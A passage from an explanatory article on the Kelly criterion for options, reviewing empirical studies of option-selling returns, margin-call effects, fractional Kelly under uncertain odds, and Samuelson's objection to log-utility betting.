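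Index puts seem to have failed this test for most of their history. *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (Dew-Becker and Giglio) reports that index options used to have sharply negative alphas. *An Empirical Portfolio Perspective on Option Pricing Anomalies* (Driessen and Maenhout, 2007) uses data from 1987 to 2001, including the 1987 crash, and concludes that investors with standard risk-averse preferences should have sold out-of-the-money puts. But large crashes are so rare that such estimates are very uncertain. Broadie, Chernov and Johannes find that even the high historical returns from selling these puts are statistically consistent with the Black–Scholes model.

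Dubach describes a study by Patrick Causley of One River Asset Management that reaches the opposite conclusion. Causley adds enough shares to offset the puts' negative exposure to the market. Over about 40 years, the resulting portfolio returned more than the index and had a smaller worst fall. That is hard to reconcile with negative alphas over much of the same period, and Dubach points out that the option indices used in such studies don't fully include trading costs.

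Prices have also changed. Dew-Becker and Giglio find that over the past 15 years the alphas of index options have become indistinguishable from zero. Harbourfront Technologies' *Is the VRP Still the Same Risk Premium?* (2026) summarises the reasons given in a June 2026 version of their paper: small investors can now sell options more easily, dealers are less exposed to losses on options they have sold, and hedging has become cheaper.

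A Kelly investor would still want a little insurance at zero alpha, because the straight line understates the weight on a crash. In the example with the 60 per cent crash, alpha is zero when insurance costs 0.154, but the investor would pay up to 0.162, about 5 per cent more. Faias and Santa-Clara report a 10 per cent gap between buying and selling prices for out-of-the-money options. With that gap, a buyer pays about 5 per cent more than the midpoint, which would use up the whole advantage.

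## What have tests on market data found?

Since the 1980s, option sellers have had the edge more often than buyers, especially in options that pay only after a large price move. A Kelly bettor can infer from this which side to take, but not how much to bet. Most studies that calculate position sizes assume an investor much more cautious than a Kelly bettor. A recent test does use a Kelly formula, but applies it in a way that changes the resulting position size.

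### Which side has had the edge?

*Demand for Lotteries* (Filippou, Garcia-Ares and Zapatero, 2018) sorts call options on individual US shares into ten groups by the expected skewness of their returns. It uses a measure from a 2014 study by Boyer and Vorkink, which found that options with more positive skewness earned lower average returns. The 2018 paper's data run from 1996 to 2018 and cover options that expire the following month. Among out-of-the-money calls, the least skewed group lost an average of 4.0 per cent of the premium a month, and the most skewed group lost 57.1 per cent.

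The penalty is concentrated in the three most skewed groups, which lost an average of 22, 28 and 57 per cent a month. Average monthly returns in the other seven groups ranged from about −9 to +5 per cent. Calls with a strike price close to the share price show no penalty, and the most skewed group of these gained an average of 11.8 per cent a month.

A buyer of the most skewed calls who knew no more than the average investor would have had an edge of about −57 per cent, so the Kelly fraction was zero. The Kelly fraction for selling uncovered calls is also zero, despite the seller's matching gain.

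Filippou and colleagues also examine who placed the orders, using trades on one US exchange from 2006 to 2016. Customers, a category that includes small investors, bought more out-of-the-money calls than they sold, and they bought the most skewed ones most heavily. This fits the idea that some investors pay extra for a lottery-like payoff.

In *Skewness Premium and Index Option Returns*, Wallmeier (2016) tries to separate skewness from ordinary market risk in share index options. He combines one option at a time with cash so that the position gains or loses about 1 per cent when the index moves by 1 per cent, and he resets it daily. Buying a call gives the position positive skewness, while selling a put gives it negative skewness. He builds 42 such portfolios for each of the S&P 500, Germany's DAX and the EuroStoxx 50, using data from 1995 to 2015. The portfolios for any one index have similar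 volatility.

Almost every sold-put portfolio returned significantly more than its index, and almost every bought-call portfolio returned significantly less. Average returns tended to be higher when skewness was more negative. Wallmeier interprets this as a payment for bearing negative skewness.

A simpler explanation is that options of all kinds were expensive. Wallmeier points out that his method involves buying calls and selling puts, so high option prices lower his returns on calls and raise his returns on puts. He also values the options from a curve fitted to each day's prices, so his returns leave out the gap between buying and selling prices. Under either explanation, the seller had an edge, but it may not have lasted. Dew-Becker and Giglio found that abnormal returns on index options have recently been close to zero.

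### Selling options before and after margin calls

Santa-Clara and Saretto (2004), in *Option Strategies*, test many ways of buying and selling options on S&P 500 futures from January 1985 to May 2001, which includes the October 1987 crash. Selling generally did best. They report Sharpe ratios of up to 1.69 a year, for a sold strangle with about 45 days to expiry. The strangle with both strike prices 10 per cent out of the money made an average of 52.7 per cent of the premium a month. Its monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.548 works out at 1.90 a year, which does not quite match the reported maximum of 1.69. The index had a ratio of about 0.65 a year.

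Their results for sold puts show how badly the mean-variance formula can fail. Selling puts 10 per cent out of the money earned an average of 59.1 per cent of the premium a month. The reported Sharpe ratio implies a standard deviation of about 165 per cent, and the skewness was −11. The formula, which uses only the mean and standard deviation, gives a stake of 22 per cent of wealth. But the loss in the worst month was 20 times the premium, so any stake of 5 per cent or more would have bankrupted the seller.

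Santa-Clara and Saretto use a better method, finding for each strategy the mix of cash, the index and options that would have given the highest average utility over the whole period. They assume an investor whose relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone avoids proportional losses, is 5. A Kelly bettor's is 1, and higher values generally mean smaller risky positions. The investor would have sold 10 per cent out-of-the-money strangles for premiums worth 4.2 per cent of wealth, or straddles with strike prices near the index for premiums worth 7.5 per cent.

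These positions benefit from hindsight, and the first calculation ignores trading costs. Using quoted prices from 1996 to 2002, Santa-Clara and Saretto find that the gap between buying and selling prices reduced the average monthly return from selling puts by 4 to 7 percentage points and made the Sharpe ratios of longer-dated sold straddles and strangles negative.

Margin calls reduced returns more. Santa-Clara and Saretto simulate an investor who starts each month with the positions chosen with hindsight and cannot borrow. The investor meets margin calls first from cash and then by selling shares, and has to close the option position if that is not enough. Margin calls cut the average return of a portfolio that sold strangles 5 per cent out of the money from +2.7 to −1.0 per cent a month. The highest average return after margin calls was 0.9 per cent a month, from a portfolio that sold straddles.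 Trading costs would have reduced that to about 0.5 per cent, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of about 0.03, compared with 0.19 for the index.

This is stronger evidence against the size of those positions than against selling options. Santa-Clara and Saretto chose the sizes as if the investor could always hold until the end of the month, then imposed margin calls without recalculating the sizes. Under the exchange's minimum margin requirements, a seller of puts with a strike price near the index could have met every margin call in the period only by staking less than about 4.4 per cent of wealth. A Kelly calculation that included forced sales among the possible outcomes would have favoured smaller positions.

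Their paper opens with the case of Victor Niederhoffer, a hedge fund manager who had sold puts on the S&P 500 before the market fell sharply on 27 October 1997. His funds could not meet their margin requirements and apparently lost everything. He told investors that a delay of one more day would have avoided the liquidation.

### Choosing positions by expected utility

Driessen and Maenhout also chose the best positions with hindsight. In their study, as Faias and Santa-Clara describe it, the investor holds the index, cash and a single option strategy in fixed proportions. The strategy is either a put 4 per cent out of the money or a straddle, with or without protection against a crash. Selling the put was always optimal under constant relative risk aversion, which includes the Kelly bettor's logarithmic utility. Buying it was optimal only for investors who distort probabilities, as in prospect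 theory, a psychological model in which people give too much weight to rare events.

The case for selling therefore applies to a Kelly bettor too, but the size of the sale does not carry over, because it depends on risk aversion.

Faias and Santa-Clara choose a new portfolio each month from January 1996 to August 2013, using only information available at the time. The portfolio can contain cash and four S&P 500 options with one month to expiry: a call and a put with strike prices near the index, and a call and a put 5 per cent out of the money. They simulate the index from its past returns, rescaled to current volatility, and choose the weights with the highest average utility. They buy options at the higher quoted price and sell at the lower one, then hold the positions to expiry and record the result.

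The next table compares the optimised portfolio's results with those of the index and of selling just one of the options every month. The single-option strategies sell options with premiums worth 4.47 per cent of wealth, the average net amount that the optimised portfolio sold. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed annual return that an investor with a relative risk aversion of 4 would value as highly as the risky one.

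| Strategy | Average annual return | Worst month | Skewness | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised option portfolio | 16.1% | −18.4% | +0.35 | 9.94% |
| S&P 500 | 6.4% | −29.5% | −1.24 | −1.31% |
| Sell put near the index | 10.5% | −31% | −2.44 | −4.93% |
| Sell put 5% out of the money | 20.8% | −57% | −4.16 | −31.78% |
| Sell call near the index | −1.2% | −18% | −0.91 | −8.42% |
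| Sell call 5% out of the money | 7.0% | −111% | −5.38 | −100% |

The optimised portfolio had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the index. The seller of out-of-the-money calls went bankrupt despite a positive average return, because the call once gained 25 times its premium. For the out-of-the-money put, the mean-variance formula gives a stake of about 8.1 per cent of wealth. The put seller lost 12.65 times the premium in the worst month, so a stake above 7.9 per cent would have led to bankruptcy. The formula's stake exceeds that limit, as it did in the older data.

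The optimised portfolio was a net buyer of options in 27 per cent of months, and its average exposure to the index was close to zero. Barring it from selling out-of-the-money puts hardly changed the results, so its profit did not come only from selling crash insurance. Faias and Santa-Clara conclude that most of the profit came from options that were mispriced relative to one another.

To test whether the results were due to luck, they ran the same method on 1,000 simulated histories in which the Black–Scholes formula priced every option fairly. The real results were far better than almost all the simulated ones. But the real results depend heavily on how the method measures recent volatility. Each month, it uses the measurement window, from 1 to 60 trading days, that gives the highest expected utility. With a fixed window, the Sharpe ratio is 0.79 for 5 days, 0.23 for 20 days and 0.11 for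 30 days.

Faias and Santa-Clara chose the positions using a relative risk aversion of 10, while a Kelly bettor's is 1, so their study does not test full Kelly betting. They set it high so that chance patterns in the data would not affect the positions too much. They report similar performance at 7 and 13 but give no results for 1.

When returns are small and roughly normal, the best position is inversely proportional to risk aversion. A Kelly bettor who believed the same simulated odds would therefore have wanted positions roughly ten times as large. At that size, the worst month would have caused a loss of 184 per cent. (The true multiple would differ somewhat, because logarithmic utility rules out any position that loses everything in a simulated outcome.)

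The strategy's actual returns supported much less than that. The mean-variance formula, applied to those returns with hindsight, gives a multiple of about 4.5, whereas it would have given one closer to ten if the simulated odds had been accurate. The ratio of edge to variance was less than half what the program had assumed. A Kelly bettor using the program would therefore have staked more than twice the best amount, and for bets with a small edge, growth disappears at about twice the best amount.

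Jeon and colleagues use a simpler model with one volatility for the index and another for option prices. They test it on S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2023 and find that adding options benefits a mean-variance investor, even with trading costs and a rule that wealth can't go negative. The benefit increases with risk aversion, so it is smallest for investors whose risk tolerance is close to a Kelly bettor's.

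### A Kelly formula for puts that expire within days

Wysocki (2025), in *Sizing the Risk*, tests three ways to size sales of S&P 500 puts that expire the same day or up to five days later. The strike prices range from the current index level to 10 per cent below it. One method uses a Kelly formula. Another sells fewer puts when the VIX, an index of implied volatility, is high compared with its recent past. The third multiplies the fractions from the first two. The account starts with $5 million and pays commissions and half the bid-ask spread.

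For the Kelly method, Wysocki simulates index prices that move smoothly, with volatility estimated from the past 3 to 63 trading days. He tests 240 combinations of expiry, strike price and volatility estimate on data from 2018 to 2023. Annual returns range from −25 to +52 per cent. All the versions that sold puts 10 per cent out of the money were profitable, while those that sold puts at the current index level often fell more than 60 per cent from their peak.

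He then tests a selection of the best versions on 2024 data. The table compares them with the index and with Cboe's PutWrite index, which tracks the monthly sale of puts fully backed by Treasury bills.

| Strategy in 2024 | Return | Standard deviation | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 24.0% | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| PutWrite index | 17.9% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Kelly, same-day puts, 10% out of the money | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
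| Kelly, same-day puts, 5% out of the money | 7.5–7.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| Kelly, one-day puts, 10% out of the money | 7.4–7.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Kelly, one-day puts, 5% out of the money | 14.4–17.2% | 8.4–8.5% | 0.1% |

All the Kelly versions returned less than both the S&P 500 and the PutWrite index. The best version earned slightly more per unit of standard deviation than the S&P 500 but less than the PutWrite index.

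These results are weak evidence about the Kelly fraction because of how Wysocki calculates and applies it. He uses the average-win/average-loss shortcut, which tends to give too large a fraction for a sold put because the losses vary widely.

The formula also measures gains and losses per dollar of premium, but Wysocki multiplies the fraction it gives by the number of contracts the account has margin for. Suppose a put brings in $100 of premium and requires $50,000 of margin, and the formula gives a fraction of 10 per cent. A $5 million account should then sell puts for $500,000 of premium, or 5,000 contracts. Wysocki's rule instead commits $500,000 of margin, enough for only 10 contracts. The broker would not allow 5,000, but the example shows that the rule does not give the stake that maximises growth in Wysocki's own simulation.

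For the options furthest out of the money, the simulation hardly affects the size. If annual volatility is 15 per cent, a 10 per cent fall in one day is more than ten standard deviations, so a smooth model will almost never produce one. The formula then has no average loss to use. In 2024, the combined method and the VIX method both returned 0.95 per cent on same-day puts 10 per cent out of the money. The combined method multiplies the VIX-based size by the Kelly fraction, so the Kelly fraction must have been close to 1 almost every day.

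A fraction of 1 commits the whole account to margin, which is about 10 to 15 per cent of the index value for each put. In a one-day fall like the one on 19 October 1987, a put sold 5 per cent out of the money would cost the seller 15.5 per cent of the index value, more than the entire account. The largest one-day fall in Wysocki's data was 12 per cent.

The study is therefore useful evidence about a particular set of trading rules. It isn't evidence for or against Kelly betting, despite its strong returns in earlier years and weak returns in 2024.

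### What a record with few crashes can show

The Kelly versions had almost no losses in 2024, so that year could not show whether their positions were too large. If crashes happen once every 17 years on average, a one-year test has a 94 per cent chance of including none. Wysocki acknowledges that his test year did not include extreme market conditions.

Santa-Clara and Saretto had only one crash in about 17 years of data, so they test how much their results depend on it. They add extra copies of October 1987, a month in which the S&P 500 lost 21.7 per cent, and recalculate the best positions. With three such months in the data, it is still optimal for their investor to sell every type of put, though generally in smaller amounts. They estimate that the premiums would be fair if there had been about five crashes in those 17 years. They consider that rate implausible because October 1987 was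 the fourth-worst month for US shares since 1802.

This is fairly good evidence that put sellers had an edge in those years, but it leaves the Kelly fraction very uncertain. Consider a simplified version of their put 10 per cent out of the money, which loses 20 times the premium in a crash. To match the average return of 59.1 per cent with one crash in 197 months, the seller must gain about 70 per cent of the premium in every other month. The table shows what happens if the true crash rate is higher. (Treating the other months as identical makes the Kelly fractions somewhat too large.)

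| Average number of crashes in 197 months | Edge | Kelly fraction | Monthly growth at a stake of 4.2% | Chance of seeing one crash or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 4.2% | +1.9% | 74% |
| 3 | 38% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 20% |
| 5 | 17% | 1.2% | −1.8% | 4% |

The seller has an edge in every row, but the Kelly fraction in the first row is more than three times that in the last. A seller who trusted the record would stake 4.2 per cent of wealth. If the true rate were three crashes, that stake would produce no growth, and there would still be a one in five chance of a record with at most one crash.

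## How far should the fraction be cut when the odds are uncertain?

Many bettors use fractional Kelly, staking only a fixed part of the Kelly fraction, often half, because they don't fully trust their own odds. When returns are small and roughly normal, half Kelly gives up about a quarter of the growth and makes large losses much less likely. A fixed cut works less well for bets that depend on a rare outcome. For those, it is better to correct the probabilities and recalculate the stake.

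### Small errors in rare probabilities

An even-money bet that wins 55 per cent of the time has an edge and a Kelly fraction of 10 per cent each. If the true chance of winning is 54 per cent, the Kelly fraction falls to 8 per cent, so a bettor who stakes 10 per cent loses very little growth.

A bet that pays 10 to 1 and wins 10 per cent of the time has an edge of 10 per cent and a Kelly fraction of 1 per cent. If the true chance of winning is 9 per cent, the edge is −1 per cent and the bettor should stake nothing. Someone who keeps staking 1 per cent loses about 0.06 per cent of wealth per bet, instead of gaining 0.05 per cent.

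The error also takes longer to discover with the 10-to-1 bet, which breaks even at a win rate of 9.09 per cent. Bettors would need about 4,400 results before the gap between 9.09 and 10 per cent equalled two standard errors of the observed win rate. For the even-money bet, the gap between 50 and 55 per cent equals two standard errors after about 400 results.

The 49-to-1 sold put has no edge if the company's chance of failure is 2 per cent instead of 1. The chance of seeing no failures in 100 trades is 37 per cent at the lower rate and 13 per cent at the higher one, so such a record favours the lower rate by less than three to one. The seller would need to make 149 trades, or more than twelve years of trading at one a month, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure at the higher rate.

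Profits are also weak evidence of an edge. A seller who stakes 1.02 per cent, the right fraction for a 1 per cent failure rate, has a 74 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 trades if that rate is correct. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the seller has no edge but still has a 40 per cent chance of being ahead.

Errors in the average return matter more than errors in the variance for ordinary portfolios as well. *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, by Ziemba and MacLean, cites work by Chopra and Ziemba which found that, for an investor with logarithmic utility, the losses from errors in means, variances and covariances were in a ratio of about 100 to 3 to 1. A put seller cannot separate errors in the mean and variance as easily, because both depend on the probability of a single rare event. Raising the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent removes the whole edge and nearly doubles the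 variance.

### What it costs to bet too little or too much

For small, roughly normal returns, the growth curve is a parabola. A bettor who stakes c times the Kelly fraction gets c(2 − c) of the maximum growth, so half Kelly gives 75 per cent of the maximum and double Kelly gives zero growth. The next table compares these results with those for the two skewed bets, assuming that the bettor's probabilities are correct.

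| Stake as a multiple of Kelly | Near-normal returns | 10-to-1 bet | 49-to-1 sold put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 45% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 76% | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 77% | 38% |
| 2 | 0 | 10% | ruin |

The buyer of the 10-to-1 bet has slightly more room for error than the parabola implies, while the put seller has much less. Staking 1.5 times the Kelly fraction reduces the seller's growth by 62 per cent, and staking twice the Kelly fraction reaches the ruin bound. Staking half the Kelly fraction reduces growth by 31 per cent, so a seller who is unsure of the odds should err towards a smaller position.

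Half Kelly also makes large falls in wealth less likely. Ziemba, in *The Capital Growth Theory of Investment*, gives figures for a blackjack player with a 2 per cent edge. At full Kelly, the player has a 67 per cent chance of doubling their money before losing half of it. At half Kelly the chance is 89 per cent, and at double Kelly it is 50 per cent. These figures follow from a formula for near-normal returns,

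P(double before halving) = 1/(1 + 2^(1 − 2/c)).

Moontower also quotes the rule that a Kelly bettor's chance of ever falling to 1/n of starting wealth is 1/n. For skewed bets, 1/n is an upper limit on that chance. At the Kelly fraction the average of 1/(1 + f*X) is 1, so the expected value of starting wealth divided by current wealth stays at 1. If the chance of that ratio ever reaching n were greater than 1/n, its expected value would have to exceed 1.

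This limit holds only if the probabilities are right. If the put's failure rate is really 2 per cent, a seller who stakes 1.02 per cent has a negative growth rate, and their wealth eventually shrinks towards zero.

### How slowly the growth appears

Even with the correct odds, a Kelly bettor may wait a long time to see a profit. After 100 full-Kelly rounds of the 10-to-1 bet, the bettor needs at least ten wins to be ahead, and the chance of that is 55 per cent. The chance of being ahead rises to about 68 per cent after 1,000 rounds and 94 per cent after 10,000. With the even-money bet, which has the same edge, it is 69 per cent after 100 rounds.

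*Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) uses the variance of log(1 + fX) to measure how far results fluctuate around the growth rate. After n bets, the chance of being behind is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −√n · g/σ, where g is the growth rate and σ is the standard deviation of log(1 + fX).

At full Kelly, the growth ratio is 0.015 for the 10-to-1 bet and 0.050 for the even-money bet. To have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead, a bettor needs about 11,500 rounds of the 10-to-1 bet or 1,100 of the even-money bet. Half Kelly makes wealth grow more slowly but more reliably, raising the ratio for the 10-to-1 bet to 0.023 and reducing the rounds needed to about 5,200.

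Hakobyan and Lototsky prove that a small reduction from the Kelly fraction always raises the growth ratio (mean log growth divided by its standard deviation) if returns have a finite logarithmic variance and the bettor does not borrow. For an even-money bet that wins 75 per cent of the time, halving the stake from 50 to 25 per cent of wealth lowers growth from 0.13 to 0.10 but raises the ratio from 0.27 to 0.43, and smaller stakes raise it further.

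Extreme positive skewness changes this pattern. For the contract that pays the square of a Cauchy-distributed number, the growth ratio peaks at a stake of about 25 per cent, half the Kelly fraction. Growth at that stake is 0.62, compared with a maximum of 0.69. Cutting the stake much further would make growth less reliable as well as lower, because it would depend on ever rarer and larger gains.

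Lotteries are the most extreme example. One case in *Growth Versus Security in Dynamic Investment Analysis* (MacLean, Ziemba and Blazenko, 1992) is a lottery player who picks unpopular numbers, so that a winner shares the prize with fewer people. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports that the edge was 82.7 per cent, but the Kelly stake was only 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million of wealth. A single ticket was therefore the full Kelly stake for someone with about $154,000.

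Most of the edge came from the jackpot and the second prize, which the player would hardly ever win. Ziemba says a player would need millions of years to have a high probability of a large gain. Growth cannot exceed the stake multiplied by the edge, which is 5.4 millionths per draw. At that rate, wealth would take more than 1,200 years to double, even with two draws a week. *Does it Pay to Buy the Pot in the Canadian 6/49 Lotto?* (2018) also cites the result as a case where the expected return is positive but the wait is impossibly long.

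More ordinary bets can also do badly over long periods. Ziemba describes 2,000 simulations, each a run of 700 successive bets that starts with $1,000. Every bet has a 14 per cent edge, and the chance of winning ranges from 19 per cent at odds of 5 to 1 to 57 per cent at even money. The table gives the results.

| Multiple of Kelly | Worst final wealth | Finished behind | Made more than 10 times the start | Made more than 100 times the start |
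|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | 12.4% | 59% | 24% |
| 0.75 | $56 | 7.3% | 59% | 14% |
| 0.5 | $111 | 3.5% | 46% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | $513 | 2.2% | 5% | 0 |

Three-quarters Kelly was as likely as full Kelly to multiply the money by ten, and it lost money in far fewer histories. Full Kelly did better only in the very best outcomes. The bettor knew the exact odds in every history, so all the losses in the table came from bad luck.

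### Fractional Kelly as a correction for noisy estimates

A trader who searches for profitable bets tends to choose those whose edge looks largest, and some of them look good only because of luck. Their apparent edge is therefore too high on average, and so is the Kelly fraction calculated from it. Li (2026) works out in *The Axiomatic Trader* how much of that fraction the trader should stake.

Let s be the standard deviation of the true Sharpe ratios among the strategies the trader might find, and let t be the standard error of the estimated Sharpe ratio. Li assumes that the true ratios are normally distributed around zero, that the estimation error is also normal, and that the first two terms of the power series are enough to describe growth. If the trader stakes c times the Kelly fraction given by the raw estimate, average growth is

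G(c) ≈ cs² − c²(s² + t²)/2.

The first term is the growth from the part of the estimate that is real. The second is the cost of variance, which noise increases because it makes the positions larger. The best multiple is

c = s²/(s² + t²).

If half the variation in the estimates is noise, the trader should use half Kelly. Full Kelly would then produce no growth on average.

Li uses this to derive a ceiling. Suppose the best achievable Sharpe ratio per period is ρ, and the trader fits d parameters to n independent periods of data. Then s is at most ρ and t² is at least d/n, which gives

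c ≤ 1/(1 + d/(ρ²n)).

For example, with a best monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2 and 100 months of data, ρ²n is 4. A trader who fits one parameter should then stake at most 80 per cent of the apparent Kelly fraction, and a trader who fits four should stake at most half. Li describes four parameters as the most these data can support, and argues that a sensible trader would stop at a simpler model. Half Kelly is therefore the upper limit for a trader who has reached that point, not a recommendation for everyone.

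Li also warns against making the same correction twice. If a trader has already moved the estimated edge towards zero to allow for noise, the full Kelly fraction of the corrected estimate is the right stake. Halving that stake makes the position smaller than is best for growth, although the trader may still prefer it for safety.

Hakobyan and Lototsky cite two studies that reach similar conclusions. Rising and Wyner adjust estimated returns towards the interest rate and find that full Kelly with the adjusted figures amounts to fractional Kelly with the true ones. Han, Yu and Mathew find that putting estimates straight into the Kelly formula gives too large a fraction on average when logarithmic returns are normal. One reason is that the formula divides by an estimated variance, and an underestimate raises the answer by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. With 24 normal returns on a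 single asset, the fraction is about 10 per cent too high on average.

Li's normality assumption fits the 49-to-1 put poorly because the edge estimated from 100 trades can take only a few values, depending on whether there were zero, one, two or more failures. With no failures, the estimated variance is zero and the mean-variance formula gives no finite fraction.

For a bet with two known payoffs, we can make the correction exactly without assuming normality. The put's price implies a break-even failure rate of 2 per cent. Suppose the seller gives this rate the same weight as a record of 100 trades with two failures. If the seller's own 100 trades contain no failures, the combined record has two failures in 200 trades, or 1 per cent. The Kelly fraction is then 1.02 per cent, half the 2.04 per cent that the two-outcome formula gives for the seller's record alone.

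If the seller's own record contains one failure, the combined rate is 1.5 per cent and the fraction is 0.51 per cent. This is again half the fraction from the raw record. The result is always the same because the Kelly fraction of a two-outcome bet falls in a straight line as the chance of a loss rises, reaching zero at break-even. If the market's rate has the weight of m trades and the seller has made n, the multiple is

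c = n/(n + m).

Choosing m takes judgement, and n can overstate the evidence. A seller who sold 100 puts on different companies during one calm year has learned less than they would have from 100 independent bets, because companies tend to fail together in bad years.

Uncertainty about a probability does not reduce the stake if the average probability stays the same, because expected log wealth depends only on that average. A seller who thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent should stake the same fraction as one who is sure it is 1 per cent. Uncertainty about the size of a loss does reduce the stake. Suppose a position with a 1 per cent failure rate loses either 29 or 69 times the premium, with equal chances, instead of always losing 49. The average loss is the same, but the Kelly fraction falls from 1.02 to 0.82 per cent, because raising the loss to 69 reduces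 growth more than lowering it to 29 increases it.

Some investors cut much further than these formulas suggest. Ziemba and MacLean give the example of Mohnish Pabrai, a fund manager who bought shares in the funeral company Stewart Enterprises. Over two years, the investment had an estimated 80 per cent chance of at least doubling, a 19 per cent chance of breaking even and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. The Kelly fraction is 97.5 per cent, but Pabrai invested 10 per cent.

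If those odds were right and the gain exactly 100 per cent, Pabrai's stake would capture about 15 per cent of the available growth, while half Kelly would capture 61 per cent. Ziemba and MacLean's reasons for a small position include other investment opportunities, miscalculated probabilities, possible short-run losses and the difficulty of buying and selling. The first reason applies even when the odds are known, because the Kelly fraction of 97.5 per cent is correct only if cash is the sole alternative.

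### Using options to protect against wrong parameters

Options can also partly protect an investor who has misjudged how far a share will move. When a share can move to only two prices, correctly priced options add no growth, which makes many combinations of shares, options and cash equally good. But Lillo and colleagues show that those combinations give different results if the investor's parameters are wrong.

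In the main example, the share doubles or halves with equal chances, and cash earns 5 per cent a round. The investor could put 40 per cent of wealth into the share. An equally good portfolio has 67 per cent in shares and 24 per cent in puts. Another has 7 per cent in shares and sells puts for premiums worth 30 per cent of wealth. The table shows growth per round, calculated from the paper's formulas, if the share moves by a different factor but the puts are still priced correctly for doubling or halving.

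| Actual move, up or down by a factor of | Shares and cash | With bought puts | With sold puts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.9% | −4.8% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 27.8% | 1.0% |

Because the investor does not know which way the error goes, Lillo and colleagues propose splitting the money between the portfolio with bought puts and the one with sold puts, and letting each part compound. They prove that in the long run the total grows at the rate of the better part. This is because, with half the money in each portfolio, final wealth is at least half of what the better one alone would have produced. The logarithm of final wealth is therefore lower by at most log 2, or 0.69, however many rounds there are.

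That loss can be as much as 0.14 per round over five rounds, enough to cancel the benefit, but no more than 0.002 per round over 300. Consistent with this, in simulations by Lillo and colleagues the mixture was not always the best choice after five rounds but did as well as the better portfolio after 300.

This protection works only if option prices keep reflecting the same error about volatility that the investor makes, because the gains come from buying underpriced puts or selling overpriced ones. The model also leaves out trading costs and allows only two possible share prices per round, so it excludes the kind of rare crash that ruins put sellers.

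### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson raised an objection to the Kelly criterion that applies even when the odds are known exactly. He argued that maximising expected log wealth is right only for people with logarithmic utility, however many times the bet is repeated.

Ziemba illustrates this with three investors whom Samuelson described in letters to him. They divide their wealth between cash, which earns nothing, and a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its value. Dick has logarithmic utility and puts half his wealth into the stock, which is the Kelly fraction. Harriet, whose utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, is more cautious and invests two-ninths. Tom, with utility √w, takes more risk and invests everything.

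If Dick persuades Harriet to use his fraction, each round multiplies her wealth by 2.5 or 0.625. Under her utility function, that gamble is worth the same to her as holding cash, while a round at her own fraction is worth as much as a certain gain of 11 per cent. The harm to her grows with repetition. Ten rounds at her own fraction are worth as much to her as a certain 2.9 times her starting wealth, but ten rounds at Dick's are still worth only her starting wealth.

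Yet after 100 rounds, Dick has about a 96 per cent chance of being richer than Harriet. The two facts are compatible because Harriet gives so much weight to the few outcomes in which Dick ends up with very little that a high probability of finishing ahead does not outweigh them.

Defenders of the Kelly rule don't dispute this mathematics. Ziemba calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and says they concern what the rule maximises, not whether it is useful. He also cites a reply by the economist Harry Markowitz. With probability one, a Kelly bettor eventually moves permanently ahead of a rival with a different fixed portfolio, so Markowitz considers it reasonable to say that the Kelly bettor does better in the long run. Markowitz accepts that this doesn't tell a person with a finite life which portfolio to choose.

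Markowitz also traces the dispute to an assumption about how investors judge a strategy. If they judge it by the utility of final wealth, as Samuelson assumes, the Kelly rule can remain the wrong choice however long the game lasts, but the rule becomes optimal as the game gets longer if they use the utility of the growth rate achieved. Neither theorem establishes which criterion an investor should use.

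The long-run defence is weaker for bets with rare outcomes because they take more repetitions to reach the long run. It gives someone who can make thousands of small, independent bets a year a good reason to care mainly about growth. It is much less convincing for a buyer of one 10-to-1 option a month, who would need more than 900 years to make the 11,500 bets that give a 95 per cent chance of being ahead.

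An investor with Harriet's preferences has a relative risk aversion of 2. Dividing the Kelly fraction by that number is exact only for lognormal assets, as Ziemba and MacLean note, so she should stake 44 per cent of the Kelly fraction on Samuelson's stock, 49 per cent on the 10-to-1 bet and 58 per cent on the 49-to-1 put, rather than half on each. The put's figure is highest because its Kelly fraction already allows for much of the danger of a large loss.
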